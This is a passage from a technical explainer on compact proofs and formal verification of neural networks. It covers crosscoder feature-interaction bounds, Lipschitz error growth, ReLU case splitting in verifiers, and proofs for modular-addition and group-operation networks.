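Two directions with the same a and different b are perpendicular, because their overlap is a sum of evenly spaced points on a circle, which is zero. If a differs, the overlap is a Gauss sum from number theory, with size exactly 1/√p. Each value of a therefore gives one basis, and the p bases together contain p² directions in p dimensions. For p = 3, the directions for (0, 0) and (1, 0) are (1, 1, 1)/√3 and (1, ω, ω)/√3, where ω = e^(2πi/3). Their overlap is (1 + 2ω)/3, which has size 1/√3, or about 0.58.

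Networks use real numbers, so each complex entry takes up two dimensions. With p = 499, 21 of these bases fit in 998 real dimensions, which gives 10,479 directions with no overlap above 1/√499, about 0.045. With 20 active features, the coherence bound for these directions is 0.90. For about as many random directions, the bound is 3.6, and even the exact worst case is 2.1.

The checker only has to confirm that each direction follows the formula. This takes one pass over about 10 million numbers instead of 50 billion multiplications. The theorem about Gauss sums goes into the mathematical argument Q, whose length doesn't count.

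A close match is enough. If each direction lies within a distance ε of the one its formula gives, an overlap can grow by slightly more than 2ε. To keep the bound for 20 active features below 1, ε can be at most about 0.0025, or 0.25% of a direction's length.

Higher powers of x give many more directions, but the overlaps are larger. Kümmerle and Mixon explain that replacing the quadratic formula with a cubic one gives p³ directions whose overlaps are at most 2/√p.

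For the joint error, rules can also go beyond the square-root limit. Before 2026, the best explicit construction allowed s to grow as d to the power 1/2 plus about 8 × 10⁻⁸, and its proof relied on cancellation between overlaps. Kümmerle and Mixon raise the exponent to almost 2/3, the most that a method ignoring signs can certify. To do this, they allow higher coherence, with some relatively large overlaps of about d^(−1/3) and the rest about d^(−2/3). They choose the directions so that no small group of features contains many of the large overlaps. The proof bounds the effect of the small overlaps by adding their sizes, and that of the large ones by counting how many can occur together. The construction doesn't improve the worst case for a single linear reading, where the limit that Garg and colleagues proved still applies.

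Gross suggested systematic directions as an idea to pursue. Using them would require either imposing them during training or moving learned directions onto them afterwards. Either approach could reduce accuracy, because a network may benefit from giving related features similar directions, and mutually unbiased bases keep every pair nearly perpendicular.

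## Interference between learned features in crosscoder proofs

Nobody knows the feature directions of a real language model in advance, so researchers learn them from the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions for one layer and reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic described an extension called a crosscoder in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A crosscoder encodes the activations at many layers as a single list of active features and their strengths, then reconstructs each layer's activations from that list.

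Each feature has a separate direction at each layer. If the list for a token contains feature 12 at strength 2 and feature 80 at strength 0.5, the reconstruction of layer 3 is twice feature 12's direction at layer 3 plus half of feature 80's. The reconstruction of layer 4 uses the same two strengths with the directions for layer 4.

Gross told Filan that this brings crosscoders close to a proof. Separate autoencoders divide the inputs into cases at each layer, but they don't connect those cases to the computation before or after that layer. Earlier compact proofs had to be written by hand for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* aims to remove that step with a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof.

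### From encoded data to a bound on the loss

The proof contains the encoded dataset, which lists the active features and their strengths for every token. An error in these lists only makes the bound looser. Producing the lists requires running the network and the crosscoder on all the data, but that work is part of the search for a proof, so it doesn't count toward proof length.

The checker has four steps:

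1. Reconstruct the last layer from each list, convert it to logits and compute the loss. This is the loss the crosscoder predicts.
2. Reconstruct the first layer and measure its distance from the real token embeddings. This is the starting error.
3. Bound how large the error can become by the last layer.
4. Add the largest effect this error could have on the loss.

Since a lower loss is better, the theorem now gives an upper bound on the loss. If every true logit is within η of the predicted one, the log-loss differs from the prediction by at most 2η, because the right answer's logit can fall by η while all the others rise by η. A predicted loss of 2 with η = 0.5 guarantees a loss of at most 3. With η = 5, the bound is 12, which is vacuous for a vocabulary of 50,000, since guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 10.8.

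Gross told Filan that such a proof might not take less computation than running the network, which would be "at least slightly embarrassing". By a rough calculation, a transformer with four layers, 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 67 million multiplications per token, 38 million of them to convert the last layer to logits. A checker that repeats this conversion for every token saves less than half of the work. If it instead computes each feature's effect on the logits once and reuses the results, predicting the logits from 20 active features takes only about a million multiplications per token.

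### How the error compounds

Let aₗ be the network's true activations at layer l, rₗ the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, and fₗ the function that takes the network from layer l − 1 to layer l. Suppose the proof has shown that aₗ₋₁ and rₗ₋₁ are at most εₗ₋₁ apart. Running the real layer on the reconstruction gives fₗ(rₗ₋₁), which serves as a midpoint between aₗ and rₗ. By the triangle inequality,

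‖aₗ − rₗ‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(rₗ₋₁)‖ + ‖fₗ(rₗ₋₁) − rₗ‖.

The Lipschitz constant of the layer, Kₗ, is the largest factor by which fₗ can increase the distance between two inputs. The old error can therefore grow to at most Kₗεₗ₋₁. The remaining distance, between what the layer does to the reconstruction and what the crosscoder predicts for the next layer, is the feature transition error, τₗ. The error bound for the new layer is

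εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ.

The table shows how this recursion behaves with invented constants. The starting error and every transition error are 0.1, and K is the same for all layers.

| Layers | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 39 | 819 | about 80,000 |

When K is above 1, early errors matter most. With K = 3 and four layers, the starting error contributes 8.1 of the total 12.1 because each layer multiplies it by 3, while the last layer's transition error contributes only 0.1.

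K is hard to keep near 1 in real transformers because each layer adds its output to its input. Even a layer that outputs a copy of its input doubles every distance. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed this addition to a weighted average and capped the weight norms throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter transformer reached 21% accuracy on internet text with a Lipschitz bound of 10 for the whole network. To match the ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

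The true constant is probably far below the proved bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the network exceeded 160, while activations in the ordinary model reached 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case, though small activations don't prove that small errors stay small. The recursion still has to use the proved bound, and multiplying even a tiny starting error by 10²⁶⁴ leaves no useful guarantee.

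*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The recursion can still use a local constant at layer l, because the earlier steps establish that the true activations lie within εₗ₋₁ of the reconstruction. But a larger εₗ₋₁ expands the region over which the constant must hold, which can make the constant larger too.

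The local constant also depends on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports measurements on real text in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, where the constant grows roughly as n^(1/4) for n tokens. On inputs constructed to be difficult, it grows as √n. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies it by about 3 on real text and by 10 on the difficult inputs. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes standard attention as only locally Lipschitz, with bounds that grow with the length and size of the input. A proof could use the slower growth rate only after establishing it for the data the proof covers.

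Gross told Filan in March 2025 that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had data points. Gross considered the growth of errors through the layers a problem common to many networks, and was more interested in τ, which measures what the crosscoder leaves unexplained.

### Separating interactions from single-feature errors

A crosscoder provides a list of features but no rule for how a layer combines them. The simplest assumption is that each feature has its own effect on the next layer and that these effects add up. Let gᵥ(uᵥ) be the predicted effect of feature v when its strength is uᵥ. Then

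τₗ ≤ ‖fₗ(rₗ₋₁) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − rₗ‖.

The interaction error is the distance between the layer's actual output and the sum of the features' separate effects. For example, suppose one feature adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 3. Separately, they produce outputs of 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Together, they give an input of −1 and an output of 0, so the interaction error is 2.

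The single-feature error is the distance between the sum of the separate effects and the crosscoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction is also a sum over features, so the checker can compare the two sums one feature at a time. Each comparison depends only on that feature's strength, so the checker can tabulate the error once for a range of strengths and look it up for each token.

Adding up these errors again allows for the worst case, in which they all point the same way.

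### The interaction bound at a ReLU neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives an explicit interaction bound for multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix W_in, adds a bias to each neuron, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a matrix W_out.

The bound rests on the idea that each neuron mostly responds to one feature at a time. On a given token, the dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the neuron's input, whether positively or negatively. Let a be the dominant feature's contribution plus the bias, and b the sum of all the other contributions. Leaving out the others changes the neuron's output by

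|ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a)| ≤ |b|.

If a and a + b are both positive, the output changes by exactly b. If both are negative, the output stays at 0. If they have opposite signs, only the part of the move from a to a + b that lies above zero changes the output. The same inequality holds for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, with an extra factor of about 1.13, which is GELU's steepest slope according to Newhouse and colleagues.

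Suppose a is 3 and the other features contribute 0.5, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. Then their sum b is 0.2, and the output changes by 0.2. A checker that has only the sizes of the contributions must use the sum of those sizes, 1.2, as its bound. If a were −3, the neuron would output 0 with or without the other features, but the two bounds would still be 0.2 and 1.2.

To get a bound for the whole layer, the checker multiplies each neuron's error by the length of its output vector, wₖ, which is the corresponding column of W_out, and adds up the results. The contribution of feature j at neuron k, when feature i is dominant, gives the paper's interaction metric:

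Iₖ(i, j) = ‖wₖ‖ · |uⱼcₖⱼ| / N.

Here uⱼ is the strength of feature j, cₖⱼ is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the neuron's input, and N adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. The dominant feature i determines which other features count as errors, but its own strength doesn't appear in the formula.

The paper's bound on the layer is cruder than the inequality above. It replaces ReLU(x) with |x| and includes the neuron's bias in the sum over non-dominant features. In the example, if the bias is 1, the formula adds it four times and gives 4.2 instead of 0.2. The metric drops the bias because it doesn't depend on which features are active. This leaves the same size-by-size sum that follows from the tighter inequality.

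Two features interfere through ReLU whenever both contribute to the same neuron and their joint effect after ReLU differs from the sum of their separate effects. This can happen even when the features are perpendicular, whereas linear readings overlap only when the features have similar directions.

### Single features, pairs and larger groups

The shortest version of the proof runs each feature through the network separately and adds up the errors. It doesn't track which feature is strongest at each neuron, so it has to treat every feature as the strongest. In an example Gross gave Filan, 100 features are active at once. For each feature, the proof then has 99 error terms, one from each other feature, and each term is as large as it would be if that feature were the strongest.

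Considering features in pairs lets the proof compare each feature with the dominant one. This takes roughly n² forward passes (runs of the network) for n features. Gross compared this approach to a common approximation in physics that keeps the constant, linear and quadratic terms and drops the rest. Considering pairs is the first correction to the assumption that features don't interact.

Gross suggested extending the analysis to triples or quadruples only where the metric shows that several features interact. With 1,536 features, checking pairs takes about 2.4 million forward passes, but there are about 600 million different triples. Checking every triple would take more work than running the network on a whole dataset of 2.1 million stories with 200 tokens each, which contains 420 million tokens.

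At a single ReLU neuron, two features have a simple interaction. Leaving the bias aside, if they contribute p and q, the difference between their joint and separate effects is

ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q).

The interaction error between two features that contribute p and q to a neuron is zero when p and q have the same sign. When the signs differ, its size is the smaller of |p| and |q|. A proof that handles the two largest features together can therefore set the interaction error between them to zero whenever their contributions have the same sign. A proof that treats only the largest feature as dominant would count the other's whole contribution as an error.

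*Interactions between crosscoder features* extends this to the m largest features at each neuron. It bounds the remaining features by their sizes and divides the joint effect of the m features among pairs using Shapley-Taylor interaction indices, which average the effect of adding two features together over different sets of features already present. Computing the indices exactly requires considering 16 combinations at every neuron for four features and about a million for 20.

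Evidence from larger models suggests that pairs are a sensible default for typical behavior. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 strongest autoencoder features at one text position and measured how the model's behavior changed. They used six tasks on each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Adding up the effects of single features ranked unseen subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of task and model.

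These are averages over random subsets, so they don't provide the bound that a proof needs. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single effects left a median of only 2.2% of the variance unexplained. But 16 features have 65,536 subsets, and if nearly all of that unexplained variance came from one subset, the prediction for it could be off by about 38 standard deviations. The average doesn't rule this out, though there is no reason to expect it.

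### Clusters of data points

A proof can run the recursion once for all the data, using the worst error found anywhere, or separately for each data point, which takes about as much work as running the network. As with the case splits for Max-of-K, running it once for each cluster of inputs that the network processes similarly may give a better trade-off.

Suppose a layer's interaction error is 0.1 on 990 data points and 2 on the other 10. If all the points are in one cluster, the bound for every point is the worst-case error, 2. Putting the 10 difficult points in a separate cluster lowers the average error bound to 0.119. The encoded dataset can guide the clustering, because the checker can read off which features are active without running the network. A cluster with few possible features also has fewer interactions to bound.

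The choice of cluster also determines whether the interaction metric saves any work, which it does only if one calculation of the bound covers many tokens. In the experiments, the dominant feature at each neuron can change from token to token, so to identify it, a checker has to look up the contributions of all the active features for each token. Adding those contributions with their signs gives the neuron's exact input for the reconstruction, which makes the interaction bound unnecessary.

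Fixing one dominant feature for each neuron would allow this but make the errors larger. The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* also defines each effect gᵥ using only the strength of feature v, but whether v is dominant depends on the other active features. According to the paper, a proof could likely use regularities in the dominant features across data points, but the paper doesn't construct one.

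### Results on TinyStories

*Interactions between crosscoder features* tests the method on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple children's stories. The main crosscoder has 1,536 features, twice the model's 768 dimensions. About 20 features are active on each token.

The bound is vacuous for the whole model and informative only within a single MLP layer, where later layers don't multiply the error. As evidence for the single layer, the paper reports the average share of a neuron's input that comes from the dominant feature, but it doesn't certify a maximum error.

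In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total absolute contribution, so the other features together contribute more than twice as much. A proof that uses only sizes can't establish whether the combined contribution is positive or negative unless the dominant share exceeds 50%.

The researchers raised the share by adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training. The penalty is the average absolute contribution of the non-dominant features, multiplied by a chosen strength λ. It resembles the interaction metric but leaves out the neurons' output weights. This method leaves the language model unchanged, unlike methods that train noise out of the network. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, used a related penalty to make each output feature depend on fewer input features.

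The table shows the trade-off. Its third column converts the average share into the total size of the other contributions relative to the dominant one, assuming every neuron has the average share.

| Penalty | Dominant feature's share | Others relative to dominant | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.3 | none |
| Moderate | 60% | 0.67 | almost none |
| λ = 1,000 | 80% | 0.25 | about 20% |
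| λ = 2,000 | 92% | 0.09 | about 25% |

The trade-off is similar for other language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The features are also about as easy to describe with the penalty as without it. When GPT-4o used written descriptions of the features to predict where they activate, it correctly identified 88% of activating examples and 92% of non-activating examples with the penalty, compared with 90% and 91% without it.

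Interaction errors can be large even when the dominant feature's average share is high. For instance, the share would average 92% if it were 100% in nine-tenths of cases and 20% in the rest. In the remaining tenth, the other features would together contribute four times as much as the dominant one. A proof with a single cluster would have to apply the worst of those errors to all the data.

To test whether the dominant features account for most of the model's performance, the researchers removed the others and measured the model's loss. They scored the result by fidelity, which is 1 if the loss matches the original model's and 0 if it matches the loss with all of that layer's features set to zero. In the second layer, with λ = 200, keeping only the dominant feature for each neuron and token retained 63% of the fidelity of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty.

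A stronger penalty concentrates the computation further but loses more of it. At λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature lowered fidelity by 0.38 and removing the next largest lowered it by only 0.01. But even with all its features, this crosscoder had only half the fidelity of the unpenalized one in the same layer.

As with other ablations, these results are averages over the tokens tested, here 10,000, and don't bound the worst case. The crosscoder also describes later layers poorly. The fidelity of the full reconstruction falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so the reconstruction misses much of the model's behavior even before any worst-case assumptions are applied.

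Without the penalty, the nine strongest pairs all include the same feature, which responds to conflict and plot twists in the stories. A proof could treat the tokens on which this feature is active as a separate case and use smaller interaction bounds for the rest. With the penalty at λ = 1,000, the strongest pair's average interaction falls from 0.29 to 0.10, and the strongest pair is then a feature for the word "liked" and another for "loved".

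The penalty can't remove interactions that the network needs. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and the answer depends on both. When the penalty pushes the dominant share above 60%, the crosscoder's reconstruction loss rises sharply.

### Features in attention layers

A proof for the whole model also has to cover attention and layer normalization, which rescales activations between layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* begins to address attention by separating the average activation at each position from the part that the crosscoder's features describe. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so splitting each into these two parts gives four terms.

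The term in which both parts come from features is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Each pair's coefficient depends only on the weights, so a checker can compute the coefficients once. Then, for any two tokens, it can multiply each coefficient by the strengths of its two features and add up the results. In one example text, one pair had a much larger coefficient than any other, which suggests that a short list of pairs might account for most of the attention scores.

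This deals only with where the model attends. The paper leaves open how to bound what attention copies from one token to another. Gross and colleagues couldn't compress that same part of the computation in the Max-of-K model.

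## Case splits in networks with ReLU layers

The dominant-feature bound counts every other feature's contribution to a ReLU neuron as error. A proof can avoid this error by treating the neuron's on and off cases separately, because its output equals its input when it is on and zero when it is off. General-purpose verifiers split cases this way. These programs take a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have, and try to prove the property for the whole range or find an input that violates it. Gross told Filan that the state of the art before compact proofs was "interval propagation and case analysis".

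### Intervals, straight lines and splits

Interval propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. This takes little more work than running the network twice, but it treats the values as if they could vary independently, even when they depend on the same input.

For example, take an input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and an output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂.

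The output y is 0 when x is negative, rises with x to 0.5, and then stays there because the two neurons grow at the same rate and their increases cancel. Interval propagation bounds h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so it can only bound y between −0.5 and 1. For y to equal 1, x would have to be 1 to make h₁ = 1 and also at most 0.5 to make h₂ = 0, which is impossible.

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with two straight lines instead of two numbers. If a neuron's input z can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

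αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. These bounds are formulas in x, so terms can cancel when the network subtracts one neuron from another. In the example, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and, with α = 0.5, h₂ is at least (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting gives y ≤ 0.75 for every x. The same method gives a lower bound of −0.25.

Splitting on whether h₁ is on recovers the rest of the cancellation. If h₁ is off, x is at most 0, so h₂ is off too and y is 0. If h₁ is on, it equals x exactly, which lies between 0 and 1. h₂ may still be on or off, but over this shorter range the relaxation puts it between x − 0.5 and x/2, so y lies between 0 and 0.5.

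| Method | Range for y |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.5 to 1 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 0 to 0.5 (exact) |

Branch-and-bound repeats this step automatically. The verifier computes a bound and, if it doesn't prove the property, picks a neuron that could be either on or off, splits on it and bounds each half separately. It stops splitting a branch once the bound there proves the property. Neurons that stay on or off over the whole range need no split, and the example needed only one split for two uncertain neurons. But as with case splits on tokens, each extra split multiplies the work, so n uncertain neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a billion for 30 neurons.

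No known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden neurons, and the property to be verified holds exactly when the formula has no solution. Deciding this property for every such network in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP.

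### What verifiers could do in 2026

The best tools in the 2026 competition combine linear relaxation on GPUs with branch-and-bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that uses linear relaxation without splits, proved the property in 544 tasks. The lack of splits explains only part of this gap, because SuperSimple competed on 17 benchmarks and the winner on 24.

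The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. In some of the VGG-16 tasks, only a single pixel can change. One benchmark focused on transformers uses models with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

Most of the tasks concern small neighborhoods of single inputs. In the transformer benchmark, for instance, each color value in an image may change by at most 1/255. Some control networks must satisfy a property over their whole range of states, but these have only two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

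Even small neighborhoods can take a lot of computation to verify. In one test, α,β-CROWN ran on six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, which took about 35 days of computation in total.

Each of these certificates covers slight variations of one image and takes more work than running the network on that image, so certifying a dataset this way takes longer than brute force. To save work, a compact proof must cover many inputs that are far apart with one calculation. A verifier's verdict also isn't yet a proof that someone else can check. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

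Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. In 2024, Gross and others twice tried to compress these parts in small ReLU networks trained on mathematical tasks. Both times, they used a pattern in the weights instead of splitting into cases by whether each ReLU was on or off.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. The networks get all 3,481 possible pairs right. Attention is fixed at equal weights, so the only nonlinear step is a layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

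The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of ka for a few frequencies k. The main example uses four, which are 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59. Each neuron works mostly with one frequency and has a phase φᵢ, which is its position on a circle. Apart from a factor shared by all the neurons of that frequency, neuron i adds

wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the score of answer c, where wᵢ is a weight.

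For any pair of inputs, about half of the circle is switched on, and changing the inputs moves that half around. A case-by-case proof would have to track which neurons are on. But the phases are spread fairly evenly, so one half of the circle is much like another. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under a curve, with wᵢ as its width and the rest of the expression as its height. The sum over neurons then approximates an integral with a known value:

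∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over the full circle. The right side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer.

#### The error bound

The proof has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the integral. Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so a checker can multiply it out and store it as a table. For the other part, the curve is

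h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ),

and its slope never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance t from φᵢ, the curve therefore differs from the height of the rectangle by at most 2t. Adding up these differences across all the rectangles bounds the total error. The inputs don't appear in this bound, so one pass over the neurons covers all 3,481 pairs.

A rectangle of width w centered on its phase adds at most w²/2 to the error. If each frequency had 128 evenly spaced neurons, the total would be about 0.15, or 18% of the integral's average size of 0.85. The curve repeats every half-turn, so Yip and colleagues overlay the two halves of the circle, which makes the rectangles narrower.

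In the real weights, a neuron's output phase is only approximately twice its input phase, which adds 7 to 16 percentage points to the relative error bound. The table shows the totals for the four frequencies, relative to the integral's average size. A bound of 100% would be no better than replacing the integral with zero.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
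| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors. Many phases lie away from the center of their rectangles because the neurons are crowded in some parts of the circle and sparse in others. The errors from a crowded stretch and a sparse stretch next to it partly cancel, but the bound adds their sizes. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for this cancellation. Their printed formula swaps the cases where a phase lies inside and outside its rectangle, so the proved figures would change if the code has the same mistake.

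Splitting ReLU into two parts also matters. When Yip and colleagues applied the method to the whole ReLU, the bound for frequency 12 was 0.55, worse than the 0.42 they would get by replacing the integral with zero. The other three bounds were only slightly better than 0.42.

The method bounds the error in the ReLU layer's output, not the network's accuracy, and a rough calculation suggests that the bound is too loose to guarantee accuracy. If all four frequencies counted equally, a wrong answer 14 above the right one would score about 3.2 lower, but errors within the proved bounds could reduce that difference by up to 3.7. The bound also covers only each neuron's main frequency. Most neurons have a weaker component at twice that frequency, which helps distinguish the answers when the shared factor is close to zero and the main frequency barely does so.

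Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. The true errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies in these networks, and the median proved bound for those frequencies was 47% of the integral's average size.

### Group operations and symmetry

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) obtained actual accuracy bounds. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, can be undone and has an identity element that changes nothing. The main experiments use the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given any of the 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements x and y, the network has to name the single rearrangement xy that has the same effect as the two combined.

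The proof relies on a symmetry that is easier to see with addition. Suppose a network adds numbers modulo 5, and its score for answer z depends only on z − x − y. Its score for 3 on the inputs 2 and 1 then equals its score for 0 on the inputs 0 and 0. One list of scores therefore covers every pair of inputs, with the answers relabeled. For a group, the corresponding expression is x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy.

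Wu and colleagues found an approximate form of this symmetry in the weights. Every rearrangement of five objects also rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. In the simplest version, the network has 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of these vectors. Changing x or y only swaps the neurons' roles, so the sum over all 25 stays the same apart from the relabeling. Although different inputs activate different neurons, a proof doesn't need to treat those inputs as separate cases.

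#### Checking the symmetry on the weights

The search labels each neuron with the set of vectors it belongs to and its place in that set. The checker confirms that the rearrangements permute those vectors, that the neurons share a common projection direction, and that every pair of vectors has the same total weight. It then builds an idealized network in which the symmetry is exact. A single run of this network gives the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one for all 14,400 input pairs.

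The real weights differ slightly from the idealized ones, and this difference is a new noise term. Wu and colleagues bound the largest change in any answer's score by the sum of three parts:

- the length of the longest row of changes in the output weights, times the length of the vector of neuron outputs;
- the length of the longest row of idealized output weights, times the length of the change in neuron outputs;
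- the largest change in the output biases.

The checker adds the exact drop in the right answer's score. If the total is smaller than the margin, the pair counts as correct.

For m neurons and a group of size g, running the network on every pair takes order mg³ operations, and this proof takes order mg². Checking the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, a much smaller saving than the factor of 120 that the operation counts might suggest.

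#### Which networks the proof certifies

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on this group. The networks' mean accuracy is 100% by brute force, while the proof certifies 50.4% on average. It certifies at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half. All pairs share the same margin, so for a given network the proof tends to succeed on nearly all pairs or on none.

By inspection, 55 of the networks fit the explanation, and their mean certified accuracy is 91.7%. The remaining networks add essentially nothing to the overall average. In some of these, the projection direction varies between neurons, and those networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights. Others lack neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that the networks with missing neurons approximate the full sum as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

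#### How earlier explanations fared

Two earlier papers had explained the same kind of network differently. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found that each neuron uses entries from one matrix representation of the group, and proposed that the network multiplies these matrices. They didn't explain how the ReLUs do this multiplication. Stander and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron responds almost identically to all the rearrangements within certain subsets, called cosets. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves object 2 to position 4.

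Both observations hold in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. The coset pattern also suggests a shorter proof, since a checker could test one member of each subset. But the proof they built this way certified 0% for every network. The explanation doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds to the different subsets, so the proof has to assume the worst case. They caution that a vacuous bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof might need fewer pessimistic assumptions.

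The usual tests had not revealed this gap. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by altering parts of a network and measuring its performance. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53, where the explanation can't apply because the only cosets are single numbers and the whole set. The alterations affected performance in the same direction as before. For example, flipping the sign of one input's embedding reduced accuracy to 0% in both settings, while flipping both signs did not reduce it.

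### What the structure saves and what it costs

Running a network on about a third of its inputs takes about a third of the brute-force time and certifies an accuracy of about 34%. The symmetry proof takes the same time and certifies nearly 100% for the networks that fit it well. Its average over all 100 networks is 50.4%, which is also higher than 34%.

The proof can avoid any loss of accuracy because the symmetry is exact in the idealized network. Deviations from the symmetry don't reduce the proven accuracy as long as they stay below the margin, so even a loose norm bound can be enough. A finite number of rectangles, however, would only approximate the integral even if the weights followed the pattern perfectly.

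Running the idealized network once takes order mg operations, while bounding the deviation takes order mg² because the checker computes the neurons' outputs for every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues also derive a version that takes only order mg by bounding the two inputs' embeddings separately, but it is looser, so bounding the new noise term again requires a choice between less computation and a tighter bound.

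Both methods also depend on how a particular training run turned out. The cubic proof for Max-of-K gave similar bounds for all 151 networks. The symmetry proof certifies almost nothing for the 45 networks that don't fit its explanation, although those networks solve the task just as well.

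## Reducing the noise or weakening the guarantee

When norm bounds are too loose and case splits take too long, a checker can accept a weaker guarantee than a proof by sampling part of the computation or by estimating the noise instead of bounding it. The alternative is to change the network so that there is less noise to bound.

### Checking random entries

In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why a checker couldn't pick entries of a matrix product at random, compute only those, and infer that the others are probably small. Filan distinguished this from assuming that the weights are random, which would be a bad assumption if something had chosen them adversarially. When only the choice of entries is random, the conclusion holds with a known probability for any fixed weights.

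Gross called this a great approach and was looking for someone to work on it with, but had started with proofs because the rules for what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs are well established. Sampled estimates are harder to combine, since different paths through a network share matrices and the estimates may not be independent. The standard solution to part of this problem is to add up the failure probabilities. If ten checks each have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most ten in a million, even if they share matrices.

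Suppose a checker computes 50 random entries of R, the noise matrix from the Max-of-K model, and all are below some limit. This shows with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of the entries exceed the limit. R has 4,096 entries, so up to 238 of them could still be any size.

Filan suggested computing about √N of the N entries, which here means 64 of 4,096. A sample of this size would almost always miss a single large entry, since the chance of including any particular entry is 1.6%. For a 95% chance of finding it, the checker would have to compute 95% of the table.

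Missing one bad entry matters little for average accuracy. If the entry makes a final 12 attend far too much to a 5, it affects only the inputs that end in 12 and contain a 5, about 0.07% of the total, though the network could fail on all of them.

### Multiplying by random vectors

A checker can avoid missing large entries by multiplying R by random vectors. Let x be a vector of 64 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Entry r of Rx is

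Σⱼ R[r,j] xⱼ,

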